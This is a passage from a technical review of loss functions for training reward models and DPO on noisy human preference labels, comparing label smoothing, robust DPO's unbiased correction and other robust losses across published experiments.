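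On separable data the gaps still grow without limit, because the weight at large positive gaps is about 95% of its value under the plain loss. Christiano and colleagues controlled the scale separately, by penalising large network weights and rescaling the rewards to a constant standard deviation before reinforcement learning. They tuned the penalty so that the loss on held-out comparisons stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss.

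### Label smoothing

With L(Δ) for the plain loss, label smoothing with a target probability of 1 - ε gives the loss

(1 - ε)L(Δ) + εL(-Δ) = L(Δ) + εΔ

Since L(-Δ) = L(Δ) + Δ, label smoothing adds εΔ to the loss and changes the gradient weight from σ(-Δ) to σ(-Δ) - ε. With ε = 0.05, the weight is 0.948 at a gap of -6, 0.45 at 0 and -0.048 at 6. It reaches zero at a gap of log 19, or about 2.94, and above that gap, training on the pair narrows the gap instead of widening it. When a pair is mislabelled and its gap is strongly negative, smoothing reduces its weight by only about 5%.

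Eric Mitchell proposed this loss for DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. Chowdhury and colleagues derive it from the random-answer loss. The logarithm of a weighted average is never smaller than the weighted average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

-log[(1 - ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(-Δ)] ≤ (1 - ε)L(Δ) + εL(-Δ)

The left-hand side is the random-answer loss and the right-hand side is the smoothed loss. They are equal at a gap of 0, but at a gap of -6 the random-answer loss is 2.95 and the smoothed loss is 5.70. Replacing the random-answer loss with the smoothed loss makes the loss convex but removes the tolerance for pairs where the model confidently disagrees with the label.

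If 5% of the labels are flipped, smoothing shrinks gaps that the flips have already shrunk. For a pair with many labels, the flips reduce a true gap of 2 to 1.68, and smoothing reduces it further to 1.44.

### An unbiased correction

Chowdhury and colleagues' own loss subtracts the reversed-label term instead of adding it:

corrected loss = [(1 - ε)L(Δ) - εL(-Δ)] / (1 - 2ε) = L(Δ) - [ε/(1 - 2ε)]Δ

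They call the method robust DPO and show that the same correction applies to reward models. Its average over random flips equals the plain loss on correct labels. To prove this, let Δ be the gap under the correct label. With probability 1 - ε the recorded label is correct, and the numerator is (1 - ε)L(Δ) - εL(-Δ). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the numerator is (1 - ε)L(-Δ) - εL(Δ). The average numerator is

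[(1 - ε)² - ε²]L(Δ) + [ε(1 - ε) - ε(1 - ε)]L(-Δ) = (1 - 2ε)L(Δ)

Dividing by 1 - 2ε leaves L(Δ). This holds for any model and any parameter values if ε is correct. On Long and Servedio's four-example dataset, training on unlimited noisy labels would therefore produce the same ranking as training on correct ones.

With ε = 0.05, the gradient weight σ(-Δ) + ε/(1 - 2ε) is 1.053 at a gap of -6, 0.556 at 0 and 0.058 at 6. Wrong labels get more weight than under the plain loss, but so do correct labels, which are more common. At a gap of 6, the average upward push on the gap is 0.95 × 0.058 - 0.05 × 1.053, or about 0.0025, the same as the plain loss would give if every label were correct.

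However, the weight never fades to zero as the gap grows. If all the labels agree, the corrected loss keeps falling by about 0.056 for each extra unit of gap and has no lower bound. In the model whose only parameter is the gap, the gap reaches 58 after a training time of 1,000, compared with 6.9 under the plain loss. The squared-gap loss avoids this problem. Flipped labels lower its best-fitting gap from 1 to 0.9, and the same correction raises the target to 1.11, which exactly offsets the shrinkage.

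The correction also amplifies noise. Reversing a label changes the derivative by 1/(1 - 2ε), which is 1.11 at a flip rate of 5%, instead of 1. For log-linear DPO, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper limit on the parameter error that contains the same factor. Keeping that limit as low as it would be with correct labels takes 1/(1 - 2ε)² times as many pairs, or 1.23 times at a flip rate of 5%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The theorem assumes that the flip rate is known and that the parameters are bounded, which rules out the runaway growth. For neural networks, the limit includes a term that does not vanish with more data.

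### Why opposite corrections can both make sense

Smoothing and the unbiased correction mainly affect pairs that the model already ranks correctly, and barely affect pairs that it confidently ranks wrongly. At a gap of 6, smoothing pushes the gap down about 19 times as hard as the plain loss pushes it up, while the correction pushes it up about 23 times as hard as the plain loss does.

The correction removes a bias that more labels would not reduce, while smoothing guards against overconfidence when there are few labels. Suppose a pair has a true gap of 2 and 5% of labels are flipped, so 84% of recorded labels favour the better response. With thousands of labels, the correction recovers the gap of 2, while smoothing gives 1.44. With ten labels, there is an 18% chance that all of them favour the better response. In that case, the plain and corrected losses keep falling as the gap grows, while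 the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of 2.94. Most preference pairs have only one label, so smoothing is easier to justify than its bias suggests.

Overestimating the flip rate is also riskier with the correction than with smoothing. If developers assume a flip rate of 5% but no labels are flipped, the correction increases a true reward gap of 2 to about 2.5, and it makes the gap infinite whenever annotators prefer one response at least 95% of the time. Smoothing would shrink these gaps instead. Developers cannot rule out this mistake by measuring annotator agreement, because the same level of agreement is consistent with a range of flip rates.

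The two methods are easy to confuse in software because both use a parameter called *label_smoothing* to set the assumed noise level. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists both methods for its DPO trainer, where a separate option, *loss_type*, selects the unbiased correction. In PyTorch's example code, *label_smoothing* always means the conservative loss. Two developers who assume the same noise level and both enter 0.05 could therefore be pushing large gaps in opposite directions.

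### Tests of the corrected loss

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the losses on film reviews. GPT-2-large wrote four continuations of each review's opening, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1 and flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The table gives the mean reward of the trained language models' reviews after 1,000 steps of DPO, or after 1,000 steps of reward-model training followed by reinforcement learning.

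| Loss and labels | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothed, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The correction did best in both settings. Smoothing hurt DPO but helped the reward model, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar.

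This test favours the correction, because the researchers removed close pairs and added exactly the kind of noise that the theory assumes. The sentiment score also does not measure whether the reviews became less fluent. Loss of fluency is a concern because at ε = 0.4 the correction adds 2 to every weight, so all the weights lie between 2 and 3. The loss is then close to one with a constant weight, which produced meaningless text in Rafailov and colleagues' harder tasks.

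The second test used Anthropic's dialogue data, where the true flip rate is unknown. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε with the corrected loss and chose 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. They used the same value for smoothing without tuning it separately, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to smoothing. They measured how much each method improved on the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51.2% with the correction, 45.8% with plain DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. For GPT-2-large, the figures were 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%.

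Nishimori and colleagues found no such advantage, even though they gave the correction the true rate of added flips. On UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 55.2% with the correction, 55.5% with plain DPO and 54.4% with smoothing. The correction also scored slightly below plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and 30%. With no added flips, the correction is identical to plain DPO, yet the two runs scored 60.4% and 60.3%, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

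One possible reason is that training was short. DPO starts with every gap at 0, where the correction for ε = 0.4 multiplies each weight by five, and an optimizer like Adam cancels most of the effect of a constant factor. The losses that helped in this experiment reduce the influence of pairs that the model confidently ranks against their labels. They included the sigmoid loss and *ROPO*'s mixture of logistic and sigmoid losses, which scored 58.4% at a flip rate of 40%. Nishimori and colleagues tested only *ROPO*'s loss, without the filtering of suspect pairs and the rejection sampling used in the full method.

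### Hard pairs and mislabelled pairs

All these losses compute a pair's weight from its gap alone, so a mislabelled pair gets the same weight as a correctly labelled pair that the model has misjudged if their gaps are equal. The table compares the losses at ε = 0.05, along with the sigmoid loss and the partially Huberised loss with a threshold of 10. The last column shows how long a pair takes to move from a gap of -6 to 0 when the gap is the only parameter and gradient descent takes very small steps.

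| Loss | Weight at -6 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 6 | Time from -6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 0.998 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 7.0 |
| Random answers | 0.043 | 0.450 | 0.002 | 30 |
| Label smoothing | 0.948 | 0.450 | -0.048 | 7.5 |
| Unbiased correction | 1.053 | 0.556 | 0.058 | 6.6 |
| Sigmoid | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 415 |
| Partially Huberised | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 43 |

A long delay protects the model if the label is wrong, but keeps an early mistake in place if the label is right. Suppose a reward model first learns to prefer long answers and gives a gap of -6 to a pair in which the short answer is better. The plain loss corrects this about 60 times as fast as the sigmoid loss, or 30 times as fast if the sigmoid loss uses twice the learning rate to match the plain weight at a gap of 0. In a real network, other pairs can help correct the mistake, because they share features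 with this one and may have gaps closer to 0.

Image classifiers show both sides of this trade-off. Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction*, point out that cross-entropy gives extra weight to both hard and mislabelled examples. They compared several losses on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of label noise, including the mean absolute error, which is linear in the predicted probability and is the many-class counterpart of the sigmoid loss. They also tested their own method, logit clipping, which limits the length of the vector of class scores before the loss is computed. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

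| Loss | Random flips (50%) | Errors that depend on the image (40%) | Labels with real human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.9 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 75.7 | 53.9 | 53.3 |
| Partially Huberised | 74.1 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Cross-entropy with logit clipping | 84.4 | 86.7 | 82.1 |

The mean absolute error did better than cross-entropy on random flips, the kind of noise for which it has a guarantee, but far worse on the other two kinds. Those two are probably more relevant to preference data, because annotators make more mistakes on some pairs than on others.

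Logit clipping did best throughout, but it would work differently on a single reward gap. Capping Δ at ±3 inside the loss would remove the gradient from every pair beyond either limit. This would stop the gaps from growing, but a gap below -3 could rise only through training on other pairs.

A loss that gives very little gradient to examples the model gets confidently wrong can fail even on clean data. Menon and colleagues trained an image classifier on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 without flipping any labels. Accuracy was 66.6% with cross-entropy but 12.1% with a loss linear in the predicted probability. With 100 classes, an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 1%, so this loss starts with a very small gradient on every example. This is less of a problem for reward models, because an untrained one gives each label a probability of about 1/2, where the sigmoid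 loss is steepest. The problem could still occur when developers continue training an existing reward model on new data, since some new pairs may already have large negative gaps.

### Margins for graded preferences

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is. For the reward models behind Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta asked annotators to grade each preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The loss then included a margin m that depended on the grade:

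loss = -log σ(Δ - m)

The gradient weight becomes σ(m - Δ), which is the plain curve shifted right by m. With a margin of 3, the weight is 0.953 at a gap of 0 and 0.047 at a gap of 6, so training keeps widening gaps that the plain loss would barely change. If all the labels agree, the gap still has no upper limit, and after long training it is about m larger than with the plain loss.

A margin does not reduce the effect of wrong labels, since the weight at a gap of -6 is still practically 1. With 5% of labels flipped, a margin of 3 on every label moves the gap at which correct and wrong labels balance from 2.94 to 5.9. This helps separate clearly different responses, but the scores no longer represent Bradley–Terry log-odds.

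The margin method needs graded labels because using the same margin for every pair would also force apart the rewards of responses that are nearly equal in quality. Grades can instead set a target probability for each pair. With targets of 0.6 for a slight preference and 0.95 for a strong one, the loss would be lowest at reward gaps of 0.41 and 2.94, so the grade would determine where the gap stops growing.

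### Setting the weights from the data

A fixed threshold may suit one stage of training and not another. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* describes a version of partial Huberisation that chooses a new threshold at every step. The method fits two bell curves to the losses in a batch and takes the one with the lower average to represent the correctly labelled examples. It then estimates the ratio of the size of the mislabelled examples' gradients to that of the correctly labelled ones at each possible threshold. Minimising this ratio would clip almost everything, so the method aims for a preset ratio slightly above 1.

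On CIFAR-10 with random flips at 50%, this method reached 85.2% accuracy and a fixed threshold reached 84.6%. The difference was much larger when errors depended on the image, with 78.3% for this method and 44.2% for the fixed threshold. A simpler moving-average rule reached 73.1% on the image-dependent errors and did slightly better than the full method on real human errors, so most of the benefit may come from letting the threshold change at all.

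Preference data would be harder to sort in this way. At the start of training, every pair has a loss near 0.69, so the losses don't form two groups. Later, a minority preference at a gap of -1 has the same loss as a misclick at that gap. The two bell curves might then separate easy pairs from close ones instead of correct labels from wrong ones.

*DPO-PRO* (2025) accounts for uncertainty in the preference probabilities by training against unfavourable values within a limited range. This is equivalent to adding a penalty to DPO for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak. Label smoothing, by contrast, adds the same penalty of ε per unit of gap whether annotators were unanimous or almost evenly split.

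Information about the annotators can help separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones. *RE-PO* rejects the assumption that all labels are equally reliable, citing differences in expertise, inconsistent instructions and careless or hostile feedback. Under the random-answer formula, a label at a gap of -3 has a weight of 0.78 if its annotator's flip rate is 1%, but only 0.12 if the rate is 20%. Weighting labels this way would let careful annotators correct the model's mistakes and limit the influence of careless ones. Estimating the flip rates requires many labels from each annotator and a record of who labelled each pair.

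## Experiments on reward models trained with noisy preferences

Several noise-aware losses need an assumed flip rate, but annotator agreement does not separate mistakes from ordinary disagreement.

### How often annotators agree

Agreement on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dialogue dataset used in many of these experiments, is lower than the 72.6% among Ouyang and colleagues' labelers. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each judged 20 of the dataset's pairs and agreed with the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. If all pairs are equally hard, 63% agreement means that about 25% of labels favour the less popular response, and 56.1% means about 33%.

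Most of the labels that annotators disagree on are probably not mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets that record each annotator's judgement separately. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and found that more than three quarters of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Published noise rates often don't separate such disagreements from mistakes. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites rates of 19% to 37% for crowd workers, but it counts any departure from a reference judgement, such as an expert's, as noise.

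Errors in real preference data can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that nobody found until months after the release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. In an experiment, Wu sometimes showed participants the response they had rejected and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. They did not object in 91% of these trials, so asking annotators to justify their choices would not reliably catch recording errors.

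### Ranking accuracy under random flips

Researchers usually simulate noise by reversing a fixed share of the labels at random. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), for example, tests reward-model losses with 20% and 40% of labels reversed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls this a standard protocol, meant to represent annotations that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips imitate misclicks well, but not subjective judgements, which depend on the content of the responses.

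Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets with 30% of the labels reversed. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each model kept.

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
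| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant" and report little change in performance until 30% to 40% of labels are reversed. The percentages of original accuracy retained make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing still gets half the pairs right. A model with an original accuracy of 65% would keep 77% of it by guessing. The 78.9% for Llama 2 on HH-RLHF could therefore be little better than guessing.

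Large datasets can tolerate many flipped labels partly because their pairs are redundant. At a flip rate of 30%, a label carries at most 16% of the information about the reward gap that it carried before. But on HH-RLHF, Shen and colleagues needed only 10% to 25% of the data to reach 95% of the accuracy they got with all of it. From the loss of information alone, we would expect a smaller drop in accuracy than most of their HH-RLHF models showed. These models may also have fitted some of the wrong labels.

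Flipping labels mostly moved the predicted probabilities towards 0.5 instead of reversing them, as expected if flips compress the reward gaps. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also lowered the calibration error, the average difference between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.183 to 0.086. This does not make the noisy model more useful because, as the researchers point out, a model that always predicts the average label has no calibration error.

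### Gaps shrink before accuracy falls

Wu measured gaps as well as accuracy. Wu trained two base models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion, using the plain pairwise logistic loss for one epoch on the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. The experiment used flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%, and repeated each run with several random seeds.

At a flip rate of 10%, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. At a flip rate of 30%, DeBERTa ranked more than 61% of test pairs correctly. The average gap shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results at the five flip rates and estimated that the gap halves at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

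The compression formula for random flips explains the first figure better than the second. Under the formula, a flip rate of 16% halves a gap of about 2.7, and 25% is enough to halve even the smallest gaps, so the formula cannot account for 33%. Wu suggests that greater capacity makes the larger model more robust. The AdamW optimizer might also contribute, because it can partly offset a weaker average gradient, but the experiment did not test either explanation.

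A developer who monitors only accuracy would miss this change, although smaller gaps weaken the reward relative to the drift penalty in reinforcement learning.

### The quality of the selected or trained responses

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This would happen even if the scores were useless, because the highest of 64 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 8.

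Gao and colleagues studied how noisy preferences affect language models trained with DPO. They trained a 770-million-parameter model for summarization and dialogue, using labels from an 11-billion-parameter reward model whose preferences they treated as the true ones. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of its starting model. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise, but made it worse at 50%.

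Random label flips leave a signal proportional to 1 - 2ε, which helps explain this pattern. Raising ε from 0 to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, which a large dataset can make up for, but raising it from 40% to 50% removes all the signal that remains.

Gao's and Shen's results are therefore closer than "highly sensitive" and "extremely noise invariant" suggest, since in both, most of the damage occurs at high flip rates. But the rates are not directly comparable, because Gao's labels were all correct before noise was added, whereas Shen's came from datasets that already contained disagreement. If 25% of the original labels favour the less popular response, reversing 30% of all labels at random leaves 60% in favour of the more popular one, compared with 70% in Gao's setting.

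*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, is the most recent of these experiments and tests label disagreement without flipping any labels. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true rewards, and the researchers used them to sample 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the noiseless ones. The researchers then trained smaller reward models for one epoch with the plain loss and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses.

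With noiseless labels, the highest true reward the researchers could reach this way grew in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Noisy labels produced the same trend with a slightly looser fit. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the formula explained 95.1% of the variation with noisy labels and 99.2% without noise. The researchers fitted the height and slope of each curve separately, so the similar fit shows only that the trend keeps its shape, and noise may still have lowered the reward. The test also favours the pairwise logistic loss, because the noise exactly matched the loss's assumption.

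### Errors that fall on particular pairs

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied noise in graded preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven levels, from a strong preference for one response through a tie to a strong preference for the other. Their loss is related to the pairwise logistic loss, but it uses learned thresholds to divide the range of reward gaps into seven parts, one for each level. Training maximises the probability of the recorded level.

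In one test, some of the labels were replaced with levels drawn at random. A random level reverses the direction of a preference only three times in seven, so far fewer labels are reversed than replaced. The second column of the table gives the approximate share reversed, assuming the original labels are not ties. The other columns give average accuracy on two benchmarks.

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
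|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

In the last row, 43% of the labels are correct, 43% are wrong and 14% are ties, so the model has nothing to learn from. The first row's RewardBench score may not be fully comparable with the others. It is identical to a score from the main experiments, where models trained for eight epochs, whereas the noisy models trained for five.

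In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 0.846. A shift of one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it, so the test shows that the method tolerates errors in the strength of a preference but gives little evidence about how it handles reversed labels.

Experiments conflict on whether it matters which pairs have the wrong labels. Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two kinds of noise that make mistakes more likely on close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm at the same overall rate. Wu reversed all the labels in a chosen 30% of the data. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins changed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences on the test set, compared with 23% for the pairs with the largest margins and 20% for random flips at the same rate.

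The results differ partly because no pair in Gao's experiment was more likely to have a wrong label than a right one, so the average update still pushed each reward gap in the correct direction. In Wu's experiment, every label in the group selected for reversal was wrong, and the model could learn the opposite rule for such pairs. This does not explain why reversing the easiest pairs did so much less damage than reversing the hardest.

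### Searching for wrong labels

Wang and colleagues tried to find wrong labels in HH-RLHF. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders and averaged the ten gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training.

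Ordinary disagreement could produce the labels that Wang and colleagues call incorrect. The 63% agreement rate on this dataset implies that about a quarter of the labels favour the less popular response, which is close to the share with negative gaps. GPT-4's answers show that most judges might choose differently, not that the original annotator made a mistake. Reversing every minority label would make the labels unanimous, and the best-fitting gaps would then be infinite.

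Even so, the method helped in practice. With the plain loss, accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, and accuracy on the pairs labelled by GPT-4 fluctuated. Accuracy was more stable when the researchers reversed or smoothed the suspect labels and added a margin that depended on the average gap. They then trained language models on the reward models' scores without a drift penalty. The language model trained with the plain reward model drifted rapidly late in training, while those trained with the corrected reward models changed steadily. GPT-4 clearly preferred the latter models' answers on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

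Wu's result is hard to reconcile with Wang's. Reversing low-margin pairs from HH-RLHF improved Wang's models but left almost no signal in Wu's. Wu may have selected different pairs by ranking them on the size of the gap regardless of its sign. Reversing those pairs should still have done little harm, because they would have been mainly close pairs, from which Wang's models learned almost nothing.

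Later work sorts pairs by how a model's predictions change during training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) uses the accuracy and loss variance for each pair to classify it as robust, ambiguous or non-robust. Reward models learned faster and generalised better from the robust pairs. Ambiguous and non-robust pairs may still have correct labels.

The length of training matters for all these results. Wu's experiments and those in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* lasted one epoch, which leaves far less time to memorize individual labels than the 100 epochs for which Nishimori and colleagues trained their small network. Good results after one epoch are therefore evidence for the combination of the loss and short training. The amount of training can also differ within one paper. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* uses two epochs when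 it trains only a small set of added weights and one when it trains the whole network.

### Whether disputed pairs get small gaps

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair on which people are evenly split should have a reward gap near zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first on each pair's majority label and then on every annotator's label separately. They evaluated the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

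The models' predictions partly reflected ties. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.66 when most of them called the pair a tie. Training on all the labels lowered these figures to 0.67 and 0.58. Some reduction is expected because a majority vote removes the dissenting labels that would otherwise limit the reward gaps between responses.

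Recognising disputed pairs was harder. The researchers used a small gap as a sign that annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. They measured how often a disputed pair had a smaller gap than a pair annotators agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5. The table compares this detection score with accuracy on the annotators' labels.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
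|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Separate average and spread | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Both Bradley–Terry models scored slightly below 0.5, so their gaps could not be used to identify the disputed pairs. Including the dissenting labels lowered the model's confidence in general, but not specifically on the disputed pairs.

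Reward models can assign a large reward gap to a pair of responses even when annotators strongly disagree about which is better. One likely reason is that strong disagreement requires a conspicuous difference between the responses, such as one being much longer or one refusing to help. A reward model that has learned which of these most annotators prefer will give the pair a large gap. Each pair also has only a few labels, so the model has to predict disagreement from features that pairs share.

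The model in the last row predicts an average reward and a spread for each response, and learns from the full set of graded labels. Its accuracy was about the same, but it detected disputed pairs better. The data therefore contained information about which pairs were disputed, although a detection score of about 0.6 is modest.

### Losses compared on the same data

Afsharrad and colleagues compared their ordinal loss with three ways of adding preference strength to the pairwise logistic loss. The first subtracts a larger margin for stronger preferences, as Llama 2's developers did. The second multiplies the loss by up to 3, and the third uses the strength to set a target probability. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy.

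| Base model and data | Margin | Scaled loss | Target probability | Ordinal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

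The ordinal loss has the highest average, but it comes first in only three of the six rows. On HelpSteer2, the target-probability method is the worst of the four with Llama and the best with Zephyr. Almost any of these losses could therefore come out best in a comparison that uses a single base model.

The researchers compared the ordinal loss with the plain one separately, using Llama and HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and the one trained with the ordinal loss misranked 282. The average score gap on misranked pairs fell much more, from 3.83 to 0.50, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration. But their method also penalises large thresholds, which can keep all the scores small. Dividing every score by a constant greater than one would shrink the gaps on misranked pairs without correcting any rankings, so the comparison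 should also include the gaps on correctly ranked pairs.

Other comparisons do not use preference strength. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) varied only the loss of a small reward model that judges whether a chain of reasoning is correct. The pairwise logistic and hinge losses did about as well as cross-entropy on single answers, and sometimes better. The alternative losses in *Skywork-Reward* were all meant to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, not to resist wrong labels.

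When researchers add label noise, the result can depend on what they measure. Xu and colleagues studied content-dependent flips and found that plain DPO lost accuracy faster than label smoothing, the unbiased correction or *ROPO*. Nishimori and colleagues used random flips, judged the written answers, and found no advantage for the unbiased correction. The two experiments differed in their metrics as well as their noise. Accuracy in Xu's experiment measures how well the language model's implicit scores rank existing responses, which can improve without the model writing better answers.
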